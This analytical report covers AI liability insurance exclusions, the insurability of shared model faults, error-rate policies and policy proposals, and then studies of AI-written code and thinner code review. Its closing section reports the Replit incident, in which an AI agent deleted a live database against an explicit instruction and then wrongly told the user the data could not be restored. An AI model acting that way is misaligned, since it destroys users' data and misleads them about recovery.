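The forms exclude any covered type of harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) expects disputes over how far those words reach. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) points out that a builder who used AI only for one estimate on a job could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it. No leading case has settled how courts will read the forms. However they read them, the exclusion applies equally to an agent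 that errs once in 100 decisions and one that errs once in a million, so a deployer gains no cover by choosing the better agent.

The ISO forms would not have affected cover for a loss like the one from Mortenson's low bid, because general liability insurance doesn't usually cover purely financial losses. Businesses insure against those through professional liability policies, also called errors and omissions policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for these policies and for those that protect directors. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS warns that a defendant could lose its cover if the plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

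### Permission to exclude, and exclusions in force

Insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By then, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkley had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026.

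*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports that regulators approved just over 41% of requests and rejected fewer than 1%. If the remaining requests were still pending, regulators had approved about 98% of those they had decided. The two approval rates may also cover different insurers or dates. Either way, regulators rarely rejected a request, and when they did, it was usually because the wording was too broad or didn't define AI properly.

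But an insurer with permission to use an exclusion might not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Big "I" calls a filed exclusion form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters can apply to some customers and not others.

In the most detailed count, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. An insurer that files one form in 49 states creates 49 records, and each could lead to thousands of policies with the exclusion or to none. The count therefore doesn't establish the claim in Rosanes's (2026) headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. In July, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should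 know* says more cautiously that one of the forms, CG 40 47, is "beginning to appear" on policies.

Competition may limit how many insurers adopt AI exclusions, since a business can switch to an insurer that still covers AI. Brokers have also objected. The chief executive of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

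About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Big "I" figures were for umbrella and excess policies, which start to pay when a claim uses up the limit of the main policy. A deployer could therefore keep its cover for the first $1 million of a claim, which it could probably afford to pay itself, but lose cover for the next $10 million, which could bankrupt it.

An exclusion can make a large company more careful, because the company now pays for its agent's errors itself. It has much less effect on a small company, which can lose no more than its assets. A firm with $200,000 in assets that faces a $5 million claim can pay at most 4% of it, and the injured person gets little or nothing of the rest.

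### Nine tests of whether a risk is insurable

Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for an insurable risk in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI and gave its worst rating to three of them.

| Criterion | What insurers want | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
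| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell random failures from built-in ones |
| **Maximum possible loss** | A worst case the insurer can afford | One failure can disrupt services on a massive scale |
| **Average loss** | A moderate typical claim | Misinformation and regulatory fines can cost a great deal |
| Frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Little data so far, though the association expects enough in the medium term |
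| **Information** | An insurer that knows about as much as its customer | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage their AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can create harmful or biased content |
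| Law | Clear legal rules | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

The Geneva Association's summary of the report singles out the same three criteria. CSIS's paper names them correctly in one place but elsewhere lists frequency, instead of average loss, as a failed criterion. The association calls its ratings inherently subjective, and they cover everything from writing tools to deepfake fraud. It considers older kinds of AI, which do narrow tasks within fixed limits, much easier to insure. An agent that only renews prescriptions from a fixed list falls somewhere between those older kinds and the AI that the ratings cover.

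CSIS illustrates the problem of average loss with examples ranging from the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. This overstates the problem, because Anthropic's settlement was over pirated books, and another example, a $25 million fraud, involved criminals who used a deepfake. Wrong answers alone still vary enormously in cost. Wolf River Electric's $110 million claim against Google is more than 100,000 times the award against Air Canada.

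In the association's survey of 600 business insurance customers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI. Businesses that had already had severe failures were among the most interested, as adverse selection would predict. More than 60% of medium and large firms believed they were already insured for these risks. Some of them probably rely on silent cover that an exclusion could remove at the next renewal.

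### A thousand customers and one model

If an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, or $10,000 per customer.

If the customers' losses are independent, about ten customers will have a loss in a typical year, and more than 20 will have one in only about 0.15% of years. The insurer can therefore be fairly safe with $20 million, half from premiums and half from its investors' capital.

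If all 1,000 customers instead use the same model, and the only risk is a fault that affects them all at once, the expected cost is still $10 million a year because the chance of a fault is still 1% a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs $990 million of capital on top of its premiums to cover the claims.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
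|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond premiums | $10 million | $990 million |
| Annual cost of that capital at 8% | $0.8 million | $79.2 million |
| Premium per customer, before other costs | $10,800 | $89,200 |

Few customers would pay $89,200 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. An insurer would probably exclude the shared fault or set a low coverage limit.

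Real risks combine shared and independent failures. Customers set up the same model differently, and some will have checks that catch a fault before it causes harm. But even if a fault hit all 1,000 customers only once in 1,000 years, and every other failure were independent, the year of the fault would still cost $1 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so an insurer can't easily avoid the problem by choosing customers that use different models. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover.

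CSIS argues that losses in cyber insurance are easier to contain because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. That is true of many breaches, but the CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS cites as a precedent, hit companies around the world on the same morning. Software failures could already affect many companies at once before AI, and AI could make such failures larger.

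Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude shared losses they currently can't insure, such as those from a failure at a model provider. This would let insurers cover the ordinary errors of individual deployments. It would also mean that their policies don't cover a kind of failure that the deployer can do little to prevent.

### The cover insurers sell

Some insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. The table gives the terms as CSIS and the Geneva Association describe them.

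| Provider | What it covers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI that performs below an agreed level | Its experts assess the AI first; open to developers and deployers |
| Armilla | Poor performance, hallucinations and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million; insurers at Lloyd's of London back the policies |
| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50 million; the agent must meet the AIUC-1 standard |
| CFC | AI risks within seven of its existing types of policy | Introduced in June 2026 |
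| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, missing usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Standalone AI policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, with limits from $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS. AXA XL's terms exclude businesses that only use a service like ChatGPT, although these businesses know least about the model they depend on. A developer can also get cover for one narrow use, as Doctronic did with a malpractice policy for its prescription agent.

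AIUC-1 is a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Outside evaluators test each agent every quarter, and AIUC insures only certified agents. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026. AIUC has a reason to keep the standard strict, because it pays when a certified agent causes a covered loss. But it would have few customers if few agents could meet the standard.

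The largest developers need far more cover than any insurer sells them. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help a company set money aside, but the parent still bears the whole loss unless the captive buys reinsurance. Liability caps in developers' contracts leave much of the risk with deployers, whose insurance policies may now exclude it.

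### A policy with an error rate in it

Munich Re's aiSure policy comes closest to writing a tolerated error rate into an insurance contract. Munich Re and the customer agree on a performance measure and a threshold, and Munich Re pays if measured performance falls below that threshold. The price depends on the AI's error rate. When the policy covers the customer's own losses, Munich Re pays without anyone having to sue first.

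Suppose an agent handles 100,000 invoices a year and each wrong payment costs its deployer $200. The insurer tests the agent and finds an error rate of 1.5%. It estimates a 90% chance that the rate will stay there, an 8% chance that it will rise to 3%, perhaps because suppliers change their invoices, and a 2% chance that it will rise to 6%. The insurer agrees to pay $200 for every error above the threshold.

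| Agreed threshold | Payout if the rate is 1.5% | If 3% | If 6% | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1 million | $142,000 |
| 2% | $0 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $32,000 |
| 4% | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $8,000 |

The 1% threshold is poor value for the deployer. Most of its expected payout is for errors both sides already anticipate, so the deployer would pay the insurer in advance and get the money back later, minus the insurer's margin. The 2% threshold covers only an unexpected rise in the error rate.

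Quotes for this policy would also help a deployer choose between agents. If one agent costs $35,000 a year to insure at the 2% threshold and another costs $10,000, the insurer expects the second to be more reliable. Because the insurer has its own money at stake, its quote is better evidence than a benchmark score from the developer.

Measuring the error rate needs as much care as setting the threshold. If auditors check 500 invoices a quarter, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% will appear to exceed a 2% threshold in about 42% of quarters. If the policy pays only when the measured rate is above 3%, false alarms fall to about 5% of quarters, but an agent whose error rate had doubled to 4% would go undetected in about 15% of quarters. The deployer shouldn't do the audit itself, because it gets more money if it finds more errors.

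A policy like this counts every error equally unless the contract says otherwise, so an agent with a 1.9% error rate triggers no payment even if one of its errors sends $5 million to a fraudster. The insurance pays the deployer, so a supplier or customer harmed by the error may get nothing. The deployer can also exceed the threshold and keep using an agent with a 6% error rate for as long as it is willing to pay for the errors the policy doesn't cover.

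### Fire, anaesthesia and cyber insurance

Nearly all the firms in the Geneva Association's survey were using generative AI, including those that didn't think they had insurance cover. CSIS therefore goes too far when it calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, on the grounds that businesses often treat an activity they can't insure as forbidden. Insurers have, however, made other technologies safer.

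Fire is the best example of insurers shaping safety standards. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association two years later. The association writes model safety codes, which have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. Insurers encourage adoption by grading how strictly each community enforces its codes and setting premiums accordingly. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866 and now part of Munich Re, took a more direct approach and inspected the boilers it insured.

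Insurers' records can help a profession set safety standards, as they did in anaesthesia. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, which studied malpractice insurers' files on injured patients. The project found that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. The profession adopted monitoring standards written by doctors, not insurers, and some insurers lowered premiums for doctors who followed them. Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. Better drugs and training also helped.

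Cyber insurance is a much less encouraging precedent. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s and took about 20 years to build a large market. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and seldom checked the answers. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

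AI agents are harder for insurers to assess than a building's wiring, which a fire inspector can look at and which will probably be the same next year. Developers update their models every few months, and insurers rarely know exactly how a customer uses the agents. Cyber insurers have a similar problem, because they usually see only what a customer writes on a form. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market, participants acknowledged that most of their answers about AI rested on opinion rather than data.

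An insurer can test an agent thousands of times before anything goes wrong, which it can't do with a building or a company network. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use the results when setting prices, because records of past claims go out of date too quickly. The tests could still overstate how well an agent will perform in use, as laboratory results did for the eye-screening software.

Competition could also undo any progress, because many customers will choose an insurer that asks for a two-page form over one that demands quarterly tests. Fire insurers avoided this partly by sharing standards and ratings. AI insurers have begun to cooperate, but most of the wording they share so far consists of exclusions.

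### CSIS's four proposals

CSIS wants the government to help insurers cover AI. Its paper has a conflict of interest, because the nonprofit Fathom paid for it and also developed the idea behind one of the recommendations.

The cheapest proposal is a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and Congress would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory incident data. Insurers could learn from the database what goes wrong and what it costs, but not how often it happens. A hundred reports of wrong refunds could mean an error rate of 10% if agents had issued 1,000 refunds, or 0.001% if they had issued ten million. To estimate the rate, insurers would also need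 usage figures and would have to account for unreported incidents.

CSIS also wants state insurance commissioners to form a working group before insurers adopt a second round of exclusions, because Verisk has confirmed that it is considering exclusions for agentic AI. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's began doing something similar for cyber risks in 2019. The deadline would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but businesses would learn about them before they had a loss.

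Fathom proposed independent verification organisations, which would hold a public licence to check AI systems against risk standards. A Connecticut law allows up to five of them in a voluntary trial from July 2027 and will let courts consider a verification as evidence. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a developer or deployer was not liable for a harm within the verified category, unless the injured person had clear and convincing evidence of misconduct such as lying to the verifier.

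Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that both state schemes bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help with the worst conflicts of interest, but a verifier known for strictness could still lose customers. Ohio's bill has the further problem that if a verified company rarely has to pay for its errors, its insurer will rarely pay either, and the premium will fall even if the error rate doesn't.

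CSIS's most expensive proposal is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made it possible to insure nuclear power plants. Each developer would cover the first part of a loss, the industry would fund the next part, and the government would pay only if the industry's money ran out. Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million for the developer's share and tens of billions for the industry's.

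The backstop would make it easier to compensate victims but weaken each developer's reason to prevent a disaster. If one of five equally contributing developers caused a $20 billion loss, it would pay the first $500 million and a fifth of the remaining $19.5 billion, for a total of $4.4 billion, or 22% of the damage. A similar share led the firm in the Hand-formula example to accept four times as many errors as it should have. Higher contributions from developers with worse safety records would reduce the problem, if someone could measure the differences in safety.

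The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is developing. The new policies partly support their argument. But limits in that market usually stop at $50 million, so it could cover little of the loss from a fault that costs 1,000 companies $1 million each.

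### Should cover be compulsory?

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The argument is that insurance would pay injured people even if the company went bankrupt, and that an insurer with its own money at risk would look closely at the company's safety. Car insurance is a precedent, since Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927 and nearly every other state followed.

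A compulsory minimum would be hard to set for the largest developers. If the law required $1 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $300 million, the requirement would amount to a ban unless developers could use their own captive insurers. No outside insurer would then examine them. A minimum of $50 million would be easy to meet but would cover only 3% of a loss the size of Anthropic's settlement. CSIS also points out that the nuclear comparison is weak in one respect, because the United States has about 100 commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes.

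Compulsory insurance is more practical for a deployer that uses an agent for one well-defined task. England already requires Garfield AI, the debt-recovery law firm, to carry insurance, and a state could require the same of a company whose agent renews prescriptions. The insurer could have doctors check a sample of the agent's decisions and charge more if the error rate rose. The state would still have to forbid exclusions for decisions the agent made alone. Otherwise, the company could meet the requirement with a policy that didn't cover the agent's mistakes.

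## AI-written code and whether cheap output lowers standards

If insurers, buyers, courts and users all stopped rewarding reliability, cheap AI output could raise the error rate everyone tolerates. Programming is the best place to look for this effect, because AI made code cheap sooner than most other professional work, and software companies record who wrote and who checked each change.

Standards could fall in four ways. Buyers who can't judge quality may stop paying for it. AI may produce code faster than anyone can review it. Careless practice may become so common that courts accept it as reasonable care. Users may get used to errors. But AI makes code easier to check as well as to write, so standards could rise instead.

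### Paying for average quality

The economist George Akerlof described the first of these problems in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which makes the average car worse and lowers the price again.

Suppose a carefully made program is worth $10,000 to a buyer and costs $8,000 to make, while a careless one is worth $4,000 and costs $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, and AI quadruples the number of careless programs.

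| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful programs on sale | 80 | 80 |
| Careless programs on sale | 20 | 80 |
| Average value, and so the price | $8,800 | $7,000 |
| Profit on a careful program | $800 | −$1,000 |

The careful makers leave the market, and the price falls to $4,000. Some buyers would pay $9,000 for a carefully made program, but nobody can prove to them that a program was carefully made.

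The result changes if AI also makes careful work cheaper. If a careful program cost $6,000 to make, its maker would still earn $1,000 after the price fell to $7,000, so careful makers would stay in the market. Tests, reviews and reputation also help buyers tell programs apart. Warranties would normally help too, but software makers have long disclaimed them.

### More code than anyone can read

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague reviews before merging them. Suppose a team produces 100 pull requests a week, one in ten has a defect, and review catches 60% of the defects. Four defective changes get through. Now suppose AI triples the output with the same defect rate, but the team still has time to review only 100 pull requests and merges the rest unreviewed. Then 24 of the 30 defective changes get through, and they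 make up 8% of all the changes submitted, up from 4%.

People may also stop treating the defects as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched after earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals. If a fault has a 1% chance of causing an outage with each release, a team that ignores it has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 releases without an outage, and by then the fault will probably look harmless.

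### Custom and The T.J. Hooper

Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care. If most companies merged AI-written code that nobody had read, a company that did the same could cite that practice in its defence.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) limits that defence. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather without stopping for shelter, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Stronger winds had been forecast by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of an earlier forecast. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had done what nearly all its competitors did.

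Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the Hand formula, still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned the crew of dangers they could not otherwise learn about. The ruling was narrower than its most famous lines suggest, because some tugs did carry radios and Hand found no settled custom either way. The case also concerned the tugs' seaworthiness, but courts have applied its reasoning to negligence ever since. Go Syfert's citation page for the opinion, *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, lists 89 courts that have cited it, including a federal court in Wisconsin in 2023.

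#### Deference to professionals

Courts have traditionally given doctors more freedom than tug owners. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, explains that a doctor who followed the profession's customary practice was not negligent, even if that practice was poor. Judges doubted that juries could evaluate medicine, and they trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit.

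Peters argues that judging doctors by customary practice protects obsolete care. Fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests. By 2000, roughly 40% of states had chosen to judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do. Washington's Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). It found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement also treats custom as relevant but not decisive. Custom still decides many malpractice cases, however.

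The law firm Clark Hill describes a similar split between construction and manufacturing. Courts judge architects and engineers against competent peers, but a manufacturer can't excuse a missing safety feature by showing that its whole industry left it out.

American courts have almost universally refused to recognise software malpractice, according to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, so software companies, like manufacturers, can't claim the deference that doctors get. Choi's *AI Malpractice* considers extending professional malpractice law, with its standard of customary care, to the people who build AI models. Treating them as professionals could lower the legal standard if their usual practice declined, even though it sounds stricter.

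*The T.J. Hooper* checks bad custom only if the injured party can sue. The barge and cargo owners could sue because they had lost property. A company that loses money through faulty software usually has to rely on its contract, and a court may never consider whether the maker reviewed the software adequately.

### A legal duty to use AI

AI review could become a precaution that software developers are expected to take, as radios became for tugs. Suppose one change in 100 contains a bug that would cost $2,000, for an expected loss of $20 per change. Under the Hand formula, a $100 human review isn't worth it, even if it catches every bug. A $1 AI review that catches half the bugs prevents $10 of expected loss per change, so omitting it would be careless.

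The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, concluded in a July 2026 statement on English law that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it (Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*). The statement is guidance and doesn't bind courts, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out. In New York, the federal judge Jesse Furman said that lawyers might one day commit malpractice by not using AI (Bloomberg Government's *NY Federal Judge Questions if Avoiding AI Could Be Malpractice* (2026)).

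An AI system's better average score may not be enough to create a duty to use it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz argues that doctors should have to use or rely on an AI system only if medical institutions have endorsed it and doctors can learn enough about it to make an informed judgment. Meeting that test in programming would require much better evidence on how many defects AI reviewers catch and which ones they miss.

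A duty to use AI could also lower the overall standard if companies met it by dropping human review. Suppose human reviewers catch 60% of defects and AI catches 50%. If their misses are independent, a company that uses both catches 80%, while one that replaces its reviewers with AI catches 50%.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

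The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI. They found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The table applies the reported shares to every 1,000 pull requests the company produced before the increase.

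| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,108 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 390 | 651 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 992 |
| Reviewed by AI | 190 | 2,604 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures suggest that reviewers had little extra time for careful work and approved the additional changes more quickly, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

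AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The company therefore seems to have relaxed its review of all code, not just the code AI wrote.

#### What the revert rate leaves out

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. There was also no obvious surge in bug fixes after AI-authored changes. In the two weeks after a merge, the author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

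Developers usually revert, or undo, a change because it broke something. The revert rate therefore leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and faults that someone fixed with a new change. It also doesn't measure whether the program has become harder to understand. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

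A steady error rate also means more errors when output grows. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even though reverts fell as a share of all pull requests. Customers experience the total number of failures, so a company that triples its changes would have to cut its error rate by two-thirds to keep that total constant.

He and colleagues reasonably interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but quality could still be declining gradually. This company also had unusually good conditions for adopting AI, with no spending limits and many new projects. Developers gained much less in its older code, where a change may be more likely to break something nobody remembers.

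### Review at other organisations

Code review has also become thinner elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes.

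The fall in comments probably overstates the loss of scrutiny. AI tends to write longer code, so comments per line would fall even if reviewers worked just as hard. But some developers leave no trace of their AI use, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. This is consistent with reviewers working harder on the changes they read but not reading all of them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, which is the reverse of what one would normally expect.

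AI review hasn't solved the problem of too much code to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of the developers surveyed had no experience of AI in code review, and 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Those who used it still had trouble with the volume. The interviews suggest that they adopted AI review because of the volume, so the tools may not have caused the difficulty. Checking the tools also takes work, and 89% said they verified AI comments on the changes they reviewed.

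### More code but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It estimated that AI tools together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. If companies had stopped caring about quality, one might expect them to release software about as fast as AI can write it.

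The researchers attribute the gap to work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing, testing and integrating changes. AI speeds up the writing, but these steps limit the final output. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests that companies move staff towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

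The bottleneck is mildly good news for standards, because it means people are still holding code back. But each release now contains nearly twice as many commits, because commits rose by 140% while releases rose by about 30% (2.4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.8). Both figures exclude fully autonomous agents, which can't publish software themselves. If each commit is as likely as before to introduce a fault, testers have to catch nearly twice as many faults before each release to keep its quality the same.

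App stores give some indication of what reaches the public. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, as did downloads of new Android apps. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

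Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people have no time to find them. Ratings and downloads are poor measures of defects, since a reliable app for beekeepers may get only five ratings because few people need it. The number of apps that find an audience may even have grown. For example, if the share of apps reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14% while the total doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 210 to 280.

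Books are a clearer example of falling average quality. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. They also found that readers still benefited from the wider choice of niche books. A lower average does little harm if buyers can find the good products, which buyers in Akerlof's example can't do.

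### Flaws in AI-written code

Studies that look at the code itself give mixed results. *Debt behind the AI boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) used automated tools to check roughly 300,000 commits that AI assistants wrote for public projects. More than 15% of each assistant's commits introduced at least one problem, and about a quarter of the problems were still in the latest version of the code. Most were "code smells", such as needless complexity, which make a program harder to maintain without necessarily making it fail. The study had no comparable set of human commits, so it doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people do.

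In *Echoes of AI* (2026), Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 participants. Some developers added a feature to a program with AI and others without it. New developers then had to extend the results without AI, and had no more difficulty with the AI-assisted code. That is encouraging, but the program was small and the AI assistants were older than the agents companies now use. In research cited by He and colleagues, projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor became faster for a while, but their code became more complex.

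AI can also find and repair flaws, including ones that people wrote. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems built by seven teams found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced fixes for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than a specialist charges for a day's work. The systems found more flaws than they fixed, even though the contest was designed to reward repairs, and the maintainers of a real project must still check each repair before using it.

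### Open-source projects that restricted AI submissions

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to decide what to do with code and bug reports from strangers. A stranger with an AI tool can produce a competent-looking submission in a few minutes, and a maintainer may need hours to find out that it is wrong.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that more than 15% of reports had once described a real flaw, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as AI-generated reports arrived. If each report takes two hours to assess, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about 13 hours to more than 40. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, which removed the main reason to submit a guess.

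Stenberg did not object to AI as such. In autumn 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, used AI tools to look for problems in curl and sent the project a list that led to about 50 fixes. Rogers knew enough to discard the bad results before anyone at curl had to read them.

Other projects have restricted AI-written code. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned it in April 2024, and QEMU, which simulates computer hardware, began declining it in June 2025. Their reasons include copyright, so the bans aren't simply judgments about quality. The drawing tool tldraw began closing all pull requests from outsiders in January 2026. The Linux kernel's developers accept AI-assisted code, but the person who submits it must take full responsibility for it, much as courts sanction a lawyer who signs a filing written by AI.

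These projects responded to easily produced code by restricting submissions, which is the opposite of what would happen if easy output eroded standards. They could do so because maintainers have to deal with bad submissions themselves and owe nothing to the people who send them. A company that has promised its investors twice as much output is less free to refuse it. The restrictions also keep out some good work, especially from newcomers who have no reputation.

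### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no further changes without permission. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

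Lemkin described all this in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within days that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Masad offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025), and announced several changes:

- automatic separation of the database used for development from the live one
- better tools for restoring earlier versions
- a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes without making any

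According to The Stack, Masad also said that Replit already kept backups that let a customer restore a whole project with one click. The agent had apparently given Lemkin wrong information about Replit's product.

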